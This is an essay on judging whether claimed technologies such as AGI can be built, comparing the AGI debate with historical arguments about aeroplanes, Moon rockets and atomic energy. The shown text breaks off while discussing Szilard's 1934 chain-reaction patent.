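# Is AGI Science Fiction? How to Judge Whether a Claimed Technology Can Be Built

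## What it means to call a technology science fiction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can do. A superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in virtually every field. Several companies say they are working towards one or both. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view". A common reply is that this is science fiction. People once said the same of aeroplanes, atomic energy and space travel, and defenders of AGI often cite these cases. The strength of either argument depends on what "science fiction" means and on how such judgements have turned out before.

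In a July 2026 interview with Axios, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned policymakers against acting on an imagined AI future that is "just not true — it's science fiction" (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). He was referring to forecasts that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, and he did not deny that someone could build AGI.

In September, the computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He was responding to employees of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, who had warned that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport wrote that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines, that nobody knows whether they are possible, and that even if they are, many key innovations are still missing.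 He also called the idea of AI improving itself a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. A reader could accept any one of these four claims without the others.

### Four claims behind one phrase

In its strongest sense, calling a technology science fiction means that a law of nature or a theorem makes it impossible. Physicists reject perpetual motion and faster-than-light communication on this ground. A critic has to name the law or theorem and show that it applies to the technology as its proponents describe it, because a proof against one design does not rule out others. Newport does not make this claim. Not knowing whether something is possible supports "yes" and "no" equally.

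A weaker claim is that nobody currently knows how to build the technology. Supporting it takes a survey of the proposals that identifies the step at which each one fails. Huang has made this kind of claim too. TechRadar's *Don't be a doomer* quotes him as saying that no researcher has "any reasonable ability to create god AI", by which he meant a system with full command of human language, molecular structures, proteins and physics. No human has that, so Huang could be right about god AI even if AGI were close. Barfield cites better evidence, a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. But that result concerns only one approach and predates every model released in 2026.

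Someone may also accept that a technology is possible, and even that people know roughly how to build it, but still not expect it soon. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that computers would need "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. Judging this view requires evidence of how far present devices fall short, how fast the gap has been closing, and how accurate earlier forecasts of the same kind were. A list of unsolved problems does not help much without some idea of how long each will take to solve.

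Finally, the phrase can mean that the idea comes from stories and so deserves no credence. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion says the AI takeover scenario is familiar because it is "a persistent trope of science fiction". Another, in the British monthly Prospect, traces the threat back from Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), whose factory-made robots wipe out humanity, to *Erewhon* (1872) and *Frankenstein* (1818). An idea's origin in fiction shows very little about whether it can be built. Both essays also make arguments about what intelligence is and whether anyone can measure it, and those need separate answers.

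*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the best-known case against arguing from films. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is among the people most worried about AI. He found that whenever he raised the subject, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objected that storytellers choose events because they make good stories. He takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: hardly any films show humanity going extinct without warning, although that may be much more likely than a robot war that human heroes win. An author also has to choose a single course of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings, while a forecaster would spread probability over many and often admit to not knowing.

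Yudkowsky measures in bits how much all that detail lowers a scenario's probability. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis against its rivals. He suggests that a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition, meaning it is one of 2^100 (about 10^30) comparable possibilities. Because a film provides no evidence for its scenario, someone would need nearly 100 bits of evidence from elsewhere to justify discussing it at all.

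He was writing against people who reason from the film to the real machine, but his argument also rules out the opposite inference. If Čapek chose his plot for dramatic reasons, it carries almost no information about real robots, so it neither raises nor lowers the odds that one can be built. Imagination and engineering are only loosely connected. In *Profiles of the Future*, the novelist and science writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) quoted the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon on a flying machine in which a seated man would beat the air with artificial wings. People did eventually build flying machines, but aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

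A fictional origin matters only when someone believes in AGI solely because of films. That person should drop the belief on noticing this, but the fictional origin gives people with other grounds no reason to change their minds.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in the level of ability they require. Barfield's is "human-or-better intelligence". Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* defines AGI as a system that matches or surpasses human capabilities. Prospect gives the usual definition as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human, but calls the notion scientifically meaningless, an objection discussed in a later section. "Roughly the full range of human intellectual work" doesn't specify an exact level, but it is enough to decide the clear cases. A system that could do a tax lawyer's job and also plan a chemist's experiments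 would qualify, while a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beats every grandmaster.

Four other terms recur:

- A *mechanism* is the physical or computational process by which a technology would work. For an aeroplane it is the lift that a wing gets as it moves through air.
- A *route* is a sequence of steps from present means to a working device, with the missing steps named. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of an automatic computer in the early nineteenth century, and in Clarke's telling the missing step was precision engineering good enough for the cogs and gears.
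- An *existence proof* is a working specimen, natural or artificial, which shows that the thing is physically possible. Birds were one for heavier-than-air flight.
- A *progress measure* is a quantity that states how far present devices are from the goal. For a missile between continents, range was one: the German V-2 flew about 200 miles and the job needed about 3,000.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

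Clarke collected confident denials that later proved wrong and sorted them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but does not see the conclusion that must follow from them. Clarke's standard example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no practical machine could carry a man long distances through the air at about the time the Wright brothers were mounting an engine on wings.

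In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could work out the distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but would never know their chemistry. The spectroscope later let astronomers identify the elements in a star by splitting its light into colours, and within fifty years of Comte's death most of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke did not blame Comte, since nobody could have imagined the instrument.

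The difference matters because contemporaries can catch only a failure of nerve, which they can do by reading the published work. The fact that would expose a failure of imagination is still unknown, and until someone discovers it, a mistaken denial looks just like a sound one. Clarke himself dismissed perpetual motion as a "wild-and-woolly dream". The defender of any device can accuse critics of lacking imagination, so the accusation is worth little without some independent evidence that the missing fact exists.

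Clarke's first law turns this pattern into a rule. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is "almost certainly right", and when he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Clarke was half joking, and explained that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. The law is a poor rule of evidence because Clarke based it on a collection of wrong denials, and people rarely collect correct ones. Isaac Asimov added a corollary in 1977, which says that if the lay public rallies with great fervour to an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all.

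### What the laws of nature permit

Clarke also thought that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it badly enough. The physicist David Deutsch, known for the idea of a universal quantum computer, makes a more careful claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. A newsletter essay, *Travelling at the speed of light*, quotes the central passage.

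Deutsch argues by contradiction. Suppose physics allowed some transformation that technology could never bring about, no matter what people knew. That permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and this one's would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws of nature would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that physics allowed it.

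The step from regularity to law is doubtful. Some things may never happen merely because they would take more time or material than anyone will ever have. Deutsch partly addresses this by stating the principle for a transformation "in a given time with given resources". But whether something is possible can then depend on the time and resources specified, so physics might permit AGI but rule it out on a pocket calculator.

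The principle can also sound like the tautology that people can do whatever they know how to do. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, raises this complaint and replies that the principle has substance because it denies that any other barrier exists. The essay adds that people can solve their problems but are not guaranteed to.

The principle also gives no date for when a technology will be built. Deutsch's example is a simple fusion reactor. Physicists are confident that no law forbids one, so building it is "a matter of knowing how", and that would be true whether learning how took ten years or a thousand. Clarke did offer a date for thinking machines, writing in a Caltech magazine article from about 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001.

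### Four questions for every case

The technologies in the following sections have little in common, so we compare them by asking the same four questions about each. We put the questions together for this purpose, and no author cited here proposed them as a set.

1. Does a known law forbid it?
2. Does a working specimen exist?
3. Is there a route whose missing steps someone can name?
4. Is there a progress measure, and is it moving?

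A "yes" to the first ends the matter, unless the law is wrong or does not apply. A "no" leaves Deutsch's open-ended wait.

A specimen proves only that physics allows what the specimen itself does. In the AGI debate the specimen is the human brain, which shows that matter can produce human-level intelligence. Even critics of AI alarm acknowledge this. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about the takeover scenario, lists "the simple observation that thinking minds exist" as the scenario's first premise. But the brain doesn't show that a computer can do the same, and nobody has a specimen of superintelligence. Pointing to the brain therefore doesn't answer Newport's doubt about superintelligent machines, though it would badly weaken the same doubt about AGI. A specimen also doesn't show how to build the thing. Trees, to use Deutsch's example, turn air and water into wood,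 but no factory does.

Asking for a route distinguishes a research programme from a wish. Once it was clear that Babbage's project needed better machine tools, anyone could check whether machine tools were improving. Asking for a measure of progress exposes routes that look sound on paper but lead nowhere, though a measure can improve without bringing the goal closer. Persuasion gives the example of the bar exam. Lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, so a machine that passes may still be unfit to practise law.

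Whether the technology would break a physical law and whether a working example already exists help show if it is impossible. The other two questions, about the route to building it and the measured progress so far, help show if anyone knows how to build it and if it is coming soon, and none of the four is about where the idea came from.

### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to dismiss a technology that people can build, and the main harm is that they don't prepare for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" because "it sounds like science fiction". He wants governments to plan for AGI even if it comes much later than the companies expect, and points out that people would spend some time planning if there were a chance of aliens landing by 2030. If C is the burden of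 preparing and L is the harm from being caught unprepared, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event is above C/L, which can be very small.

The other error is to believe in something that nobody can build. Live Science, which expects AI to become "an expensive disappointment", describes several harms from this error. Companies dismiss workers before AI can replace them and lose what those workers knew. Money goes into systems that imitate humans when specialised systems for drug discovery or climate modelling would do more good. After the disappointment, funding may dry up for the useful work too, as it did in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and early 1990s. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says in Prospect that regulators who write rules around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. Huang, whose company sells AI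 chips, thinks that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger.

People can also be right that a machine can be built but wrong about when. Babbage's calculating engines cost £17,000 of public money and much of his own fortune, and Clarke judged that he was born a hundred years too soon.

The C/L rule doesn't determine which error we should worry about more. Anyone can claim an enormous L, for a death ray as easily as for AGI, and under the rule we would then prepare for everything. We can avoid this only with evidence about the chance itself.

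## Aeroplanes and Moon rockets

The aeroplane is the standard example of a machine that experts dismissed and engineers then built. According to HistoryNet, most people in the late nineteenth century put flying in the same class as perpetual motion, and a scientist who worked on it risked his reputation. Such ridicule is easy to find, but we can learn little from it. A few critics gave reasons, with numbers, that readers could have checked at the time.

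### LeConte's fifty-pound limit

Everyone could see that birds fly. In *Flying-Machines*, an 1885 article in the Popular Science Monthly, Mather took birds as a guide to the principles of flight but not as a design to copy. He argued that nature's devices are not always the most efficient. He said a screw propeller works far better than a fish's tail, so a machine might also use its power better than a bird does.

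Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, answered this kind of reasoning in 1888. He thought birds were evidence against the flying machine, and he argued in three steps:

1. Flying animals stop at about 50 pounds. Nature has had ages to produce a heavier flier and has not managed it.
2. No engine that people can hope to build will beat muscle, so the limit for a machine cannot be higher than the limit for an animal.
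3. A machine with its fuel and an engineer on board would weigh at least 300 to 400 pounds.

He concluded that a true flying machine was "physically impossible". That conclusion follows from his premises. But the 50-pound limit is a fact about animals, and only the second premise extends it to machines, which an engineer could test by weighing engines.

The engineer Octave Chanute collected the weights in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), a survey of inventors' attempts at flight. In its *Conclusion* he estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, and 5 or 6 pounds during the short effort of rising. The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, so LeConte was right about the engines of his day. By the time Chanute finished the book, Lawrence Hargrave in Australia had built one that weighed 10.7 pounds per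 horsepower, and Hiram Maxim in England one that weighed 8. Both engines were lighter for their power than a bird's muscles, except during short bursts of effort.

Samuel Langley, an astrophysicist who became head of the Smithsonian Institution, measured how much power flight takes. From 1887 he whirled flat plates through the air on a large turntable driven by a steam engine. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) reports that a 1.1-pound plate stayed up at about 65 feet per second on 1/200 of a horsepower, or a little over 200 pounds per horsepower. In *Langley Experiments Means*, Langley warned that this figure was for bare surfaces in perfectly level flight, and that a real machine would probably turn only a quarter to a half of its engine's power into useful work. That leaves 50 to 100 pounds per horsepower, before accounting for the drag of wires and frame.

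These numbers imply that LeConte's machine, at 300 to 400 pounds, would need between 3 and 8 horsepower. Langley thought he could get an engine that weighed about 10 pounds per horsepower, so the engine would weigh about 30 to 80 pounds. The rest of the weight could go to the wings, the frame and the pilot.

In 1894 LeConte withdrew the words "physically impossible" because of Langley's experiments. He still had doubts about the engineering, and Langley shared some of them. Langley had written in 1891 that the real obstacles were steering a machine and getting it up and down safely, rather than the nature of the air. LeConte could change his mind because he had relied on a premise that an experiment could refute.

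### Newcomb's doubling argument

Simon Newcomb, Clarke's standard example of a failure of nerve, wrote after all this had been published. People often quote him as calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* gives no source for the line and includes a request for readers to supply one. Newcomb's published articles are more careful.

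In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, Newcomb declined to say outright that invention could never produce a flying machine, knowing that people would remind him of earlier philosophers who had declared things impossible. He argued from geometry instead. If two flying machines have the same design but one is twice as large in every dimension, the larger weighs eight times as much, because weight is proportional to volume, but its wings have only four times the area. Newcomb concluded that the larger machine is at a disadvantage and that the smallest possible machine would be the first to fly.

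Newcomb used the argument again in The Independent in October 1903. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, repeats his example. An inventor makes a flyer small enough to fit in a matchbox, and it carries a button around the room. He then builds another at double the size. This one may carry two or three buttons but not more than four, because its wings can hold up only four times the total weight of machine and load. Newcomb asked how many more times the inventor could double the size before the machine fell "as an inert mass".

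Newcomb found the same pattern in animals. Most fliers are small insects, and the largest is the condor, which people said could hardly fly after a large meal. He concluded that a flying machine could carry a man only if someone discovered a new metal or a new force. The metal would have to be so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Without it, he expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flying machine, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

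Newcomb's 1903 article also raised the problem of stopping. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagines an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second. Only its speed holds it up, so it falls once it stops. Newcomb did not think any inventor had yet put a workable solution on paper, but Chanute had sketched one nine years earlier. In his *Conclusion*, Chanute described how a bird lands by opening its wings wide, tilting its body back and letting the air slow it down, and he thought a machine might imitate this. He admitted that most designers had glossed over the problem and that it would probably be among the last to be solved. But he expected a machine to need only 20 to 40 miles an hour to stay up, or roughly 30 to 60 feet per second, which makes landing much less alarming than Newcomb supposed.

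Newcomb's best point was his reply to enthusiasts who said that the nineteenth century had produced so many wonders that nothing was impossible. He said this was a bad inference when applied to a wonder that people had long sought and never found. Mathematicians, for example, tried for thousands of years to square the circle before proving it impossible. Someone asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would probably have named the flying machine and missed the railway, the steamship, the telegraph and the telephone.

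Newcomb is right about this, and it counts against anyone who cites the aeroplane as evidence for AGI. But in the version of the 1903 essay that he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he also claimed that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency their predecessors had no idea of. This overlooks ordinary improvement. Past failures are good evidence about a new attempt when it uses the same means, but Maxim's engine produced more than seven times the power per pound of the best engines of 1890. Newcomb also had nothing like the mathematicians' proof about the circle, only the doubling argument.

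### What the argument leaves out

The geometry is correct, but Newcomb compared his two machines as if they flew at the same speed. The lift on a wing of a given shape and angle depends on its area and on the square of its speed:

L ∝ S × V²

Here L is the lift, S the wing area and V the speed. When every dimension doubles, the machine weighs 8 times as much and needs 8 times the lift. The wing area is only 4 times as large, so V² has to double, which means the machine has to fly √2, or about 1.41, times as fast.

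The larger machine therefore needs more power, which is drag multiplied by speed. For machines of the same shape flying at the same angle, drag is a fixed fraction of weight, so it also rises 8 times. Speed rises 1.41 times, so the power needed rises 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3 times. Newcomb assumed the larger engine would have between four and eight times the power of the smaller one. On his assumptions, the engine falls short by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8 each time the machine's dimensions double.

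This does limit how large a machine can be with any given type of engine, but the limit depends on the engine's power per unit of weight, which engineers were improving quickly. Going from 60 pounds per horsepower to 8 is a 7.5-fold improvement, enough for almost two doublings in size on Newcomb's worst assumption and nearly six on his best. Two doublings multiply a machine's weight by 64.

Chanute knew the same law and concluded that a designer should build the smallest machine that will carry a man. In his *Conclusion*, he estimated that an aeroplane can support about 100 pounds per horsepower, half of which could go to the engine and its accessories. An engine weighing up to 50 pounds per horsepower could therefore sustain level flight. Rising from the ground would take more power, and he thought engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower might succeed if inventors could solve the remaining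 problems.

Newcomb knew of a way around his own law. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could in effect combine many small machines instead of enlarging a single design. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb called this "quite true" and limited his law to machines "on the same model throughout". He granted that enough hummingbirds could carry a party of people through the air if someone could combine their forces. Yet he ended the same essay by writing that the case against long-distance flight with known substances, machinery and forces was as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be. His law could not support that conclusion, because it applied only to enlarging a single design. The book came out in 1906, more than two years after the Wrights had flown.

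The same reasoning led Newcomb to one good forecast. The square-cube law favours larger ships and balloons, because doubling their dimensions gives eight times the carrying power and only four times the resistance. He therefore recommended a giant airship, at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long. In the 1930s, German airships about 800 feet long carried passengers across the Atlantic. Chanute, however, wrongly concluded from the same law that aeroplanes would seldom carry more than ten people.

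### Langley's models

When Newcomb predicted in 1901 that the first flyer would be the size of an insect, Langley had already flown a steam-driven model of about 25 pounds, after years of work. His first models were driven by twisted rubber and stayed up for a few seconds at most. Rubber stores little energy. Langley calculated that 20 pounds of rubber and frame would give one horsepower for less than six seconds, whereas a steam engine with its fuel could run for hours.

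Langley's first steam machine weighed nearly 50 pounds instead of the planned 25, and its engine gave about half the expected power. Late in 1893 he tried nine times to launch a better one from a houseboat on the Potomac, but every attempt failed because of the wind or the launching gear. Once launches worked, in October 1894, the same machine would dive into the water on one trial and rear up on the next. Langley traced this to the wings, which bent in flight. To see the bending in the workshop, he turned the machines upside down and spread sand over the wings until the sand weighed as much as the machine. Meanwhile, he had reduced the weight of one model's engine and moving parts, not counting the boiler, to 26 ounces, with an output of over one horsepower.

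On 6 May 1896 one of the models flew more than 3,000 feet, and in November another flew about 4,800. According to Langley and Manly, no machine had previously stayed in the air for even half a minute. Newcomb could have objected that a model without a pilot is not a practical machine, but the models were already far larger than an insect. The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 30 times as much as a 25-pound model, which is a difference of fewer than two of his doublings.

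Langley then built a full-sized machine. A quarter-size version flew in August 1903, but the large one, with his assistant Charles Manly on board, dropped into the Potomac on 7 October and failed again on 8 December. It had enough power, since Manly's petrol engine gave about 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds, or roughly 4 pounds per horsepower. Manly blamed the launching gear, and later engineers have tended to blame a frame too weak for its size. Better engines were necessary for flight but not sufficient.

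The New York Times drew a broader conclusion from the first crash. Its editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly easily, and ten thousand if the bird started with no wings. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". This forecast proved wrong ten weeks later. The editorial gives no reason why people would need a thousand times as long as nature. It also assumes that invention is at least as slow as natural selection, although an engineer can discard a bad wing in an afternoon.

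### What the Wrights did

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, began with balance and control. They steered a glider by twisting its wings, so that one side lifted more than the other, and by using a movable rudder at the back and a horizontal control surface in front. They made hundreds of practice glides in 1902. Chanute's *Conclusion* had recommended this order, with the pilot learning to balance on the wind alone before adding a motor.

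They also found that some of the accepted data were wrong. Mather had printed a table of wind pressures, which he said experimenters had verified "time and again", giving 0.492 pounds per square foot at 10 miles an hour, or about 0.0049 times the square of the speed. The Wrights' 1901 glider lifted much less than they had calculated with a figure of this size, and they worked out that the true coefficient was about 0.0033. That winter they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of well over a hundred model wings to learn which shapes to use. Flight was harder than the standard figure had suggested, but it was still possible.

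The Wright brothers' engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. At 15 pounds per horsepower, it was much heavier for its power than Manly's and at the heavy end of the range Chanute had thought might work. The whole machine with its pilot weighed about 750 pounds, or about 60 pounds per horsepower, within the 50 to 100 that Langley's corrected figure allows. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the brothers made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

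The Wrights used neither a new force nor the new metal Newcomb had thought necessary. He had assumed that a wing must be a rigid sheet. The Wrights stretched cotton over light wooden frames, set one wing above the other and braced the pair with posts and wires, as an engineer braces a bridge. The depth of the structure made it stiff, so ordinary materials were strong enough.

### Rockets to the Moon

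The arguments against space flight failed in a similar way. After the physicist Robert Goddard suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon, the New York Times mocked him in January 1920, wrongly claiming that a rocket needs something better than a vacuum to push against. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and Goddard had already shown that small charges fired in a vacuum chamber still produced thrust. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

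The chemist A. W. Bickerton made a better argument in 1926. A body needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth, and a gram moving that fast carries about 15,000 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, in his view the most violent explosive available, gives less than 1,500 calories per gram, so it has less than a tenth of the energy it would need to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry.

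His figures are right, but he assumed that every gram of explosive has to make the journey. A rocket burns most of its propellant early and throws it away, and the energy of many grams goes into the few that remain. The rocket equation gives the speed that results:

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

The rocket gains a speed v when its exhaust leaves at speed u and its mass falls from m₀ at launch to m₁ when the fuel runs out. The mass ratio is m₀/m₁. For v = 11.2 km/s, it is about 42 if the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s and about 12 if it leaves at 4.5 km/s. Both figures ignore air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. Even Bickerton's nitroglycerine would work in principle. If all of its 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3.5 km/s and the mass ratio would be about 24.

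A mass ratio of 42 means that fuel makes up nearly 98 per cent of the rocket, which leaves too little for the tanks and engines of a single vessel. Designers therefore stack stages and drop each one when it is empty. Two stages with a mass ratio of 6.5 each give the same final speed as one stage with a ratio of 42.

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a launch mass of a million tons to take one pound to the Moon and back, a mass ratio of about two billion. The natural logarithm of two billion is about 21.4, so his rocket would have to change its speed by a total of 21.4 times its exhaust speed, or about 64 km/s for exhaust at 3 km/s. A round trip needs only about 27 km/s: 11.2 to leave the Earth, about 2.4 to land on the Moon, another 2.4 to take off again, and 11.2 to stop at the Earth with rockets. A mass ratio in the billions comes from assuming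 slow exhaust, or a slow climb in which the engines spend most of their fuel holding the rocket up, or both.

Because these quantities are in an exponent, modest changes in design can greatly change the mass ratio. A rocket that needs a total velocity change of 27 km/s and has an exhaust speed of 3 km/s must have a mass ratio of about 8,000. If the returning craft brakes in the atmosphere, the total drops to about 16 km/s, and with an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s the ratio is about 35. The rocket that launched Apollo 11 weighed about 3,000 tons and brought three men home in a capsule of about 5 tons.

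Both critics suffered what Clarke called a failure of nerve, because the science they needed was already available. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903 and proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen as the propellants, which give exhaust speeds near 4.5 km/s. Hermann Oberth published designs for multi-stage liquid-fuelled rockets in 1923.

### The four questions in 1901

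No known physical law ruled out a flying machine in 1901, and Newcomb did not claim that one did. He based his case against one on the strength of known materials and the power of known engines, both of which people could hope to improve.

Birds were weaker evidence for aeroplanes than enthusiasts thought. They showed that something heavier than air can fly, much as the brain shows that matter can think, but not that something weighing 750 pounds can fly. LeConte had reasonably asked why no bird came close to that weight. Langley's models were better evidence because they flew with engines and fixed wings.

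Chanute's *Conclusion* also set out a route to flight and named the missing steps. It divides flight into ten problems. Chanute thought the resistance of the air, the engine, the propeller, the form of the machine and its wing area were understood well enough to make a start. He considered materials uncertain, and balance, steering, taking off and landing still unsolved, with balance the most important. He advised experimenters to work on balance by launching a full-sized glider from the deck of a moving steamer, wearing a cork jacket and expecting to fall in the water many times.

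People could measure progress in engines by pounds per horsepower and in model aircraft by time aloft, and both had improved greatly within ten years. Nobody had a comparable measure for balance, the problem that mattered most by then, so even people who knew the subject well found it hard to predict when anyone would fly. Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901, after a disappointing season with the glider, he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

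## Atomic energy before and after the discovery of fission

The physicists who doubted atomic energy in the early 1930s were missing a fact, whereas Newcomb and Bickerton had the facts they needed and drew the wrong conclusion. The physicists already knew that atoms hold a great deal of energy. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. By the 1920s physicists could use Einstein's E = mc² and accurate atomic weights to calculate how much energy a nuclear reaction would release. Francis Aston, who measured the weights, said in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) follows four decades of this discussion, much of it about whether anyone could extract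 the energy.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave the best-known answer in September 1933 at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

Rutherford had a particular machine in mind. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory at Cambridge, had fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), while even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electronvolts. But Rutherford later put the share of protons that split a nucleus at one in 100 million. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the machine uses 100 million MeV for every 17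 MeV it releases, or about six million times as much. In the Times report, which the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, Rutherford correctly calls proton beams a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

Newspapers soon dropped the qualification. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's Evening Star, reports Rutherford as saying simply that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

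He had been just as careful in 1914, when a reporter asked him about H. G. Wells's new novel *The World Set Free*, in which scientists learn to speed up radioactive decay and build atomic bombs. In the New Zealand Herald's *Radio Activity*, Rutherford treats this as a dream of the future, because nobody had found any way to change the rate of decay, and extreme heat and cold made no difference. His objection to Wells's mechanism was sound, but it did not apply to the bombs that physicists eventually built, which work differently.

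Rutherford also made a weaker argument privately to the chemist Arthur Smithells. If atomic disintegration were feasible, he said, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". When a colleague suggested in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, the physicist Otto Frisch similarly thought that the survival of uranium deposits showed it could not. Both men overlooked that engineers can arrange materials very differently from how they occur in nature. The first reactor needed uranium and graphite purer than anyone had previously made.

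The historian John Jenkin thinks that Rutherford was more open to atomic energy in private than in public. According to *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might succeed where protons failed, and played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. There is some evidence for this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace.

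But in a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. This supports Jenkin's claim that Rutherford saw the possibility. It also makes it less likely that he was deliberately concealing it, since he mentioned it in public. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether his hint to Hankey was intuition or idle chatter.

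### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin earlier in 1933, read Rutherford's remark in a newspaper, and it annoyed him. According to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, he was crossing a London street when he thought of a way to prove Rutherford wrong. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more, and the process would sustain itself without an accelerator. Neutrons suit this purpose because they have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

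Szilard also proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction that used charged particles. Alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford, who knew how rarely either step succeeds, threw him out of his office.

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If the reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is:

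N = N₀ × kⁿ

A start with 1,000 neutrons gives these numbers:

| k | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 248 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.05 | 1,629 | 11,467 | 131,501 |

When k is below 1, the material only amplifies the neutrons an outside source supplies. Each supplied neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, or about 7.7 when k is 0.87, and the reaction dies out when someone removes the source. When k is above 1, a single neutron can start a reaction that grows until something stops it.

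The same idea shows why Rutherford lost patience. If one proton in 100 million splits a lithium nucleus, and each of the two resulting alpha particles somehow frees a new proton, the charged-particle chain has a k of 0.00000002.

### The 1934 patent

Szilard began filing British patent applications in the spring of 1934, and he assigned the one on chain reactions to the Admiralty to keep it secret. When he completed the specification in April 1935, he still had not found a material that would sustain a chain reaction.

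Szilard's main example was a chain with two alternating steps. A carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one, and then a beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and emits a double one. The two steps together would release about 3.3 MeV. Nobody had detected a double neutron, although Rutherford had speculated about such particles in 1920. Szilard's final version also relied on a particle made of four neutrons, and he wrongly wrote that a chain needed two different kinds of neutron. Since each step produces only one particle for each one it absorbs, k could not exceed 1 even if no particles were lost.

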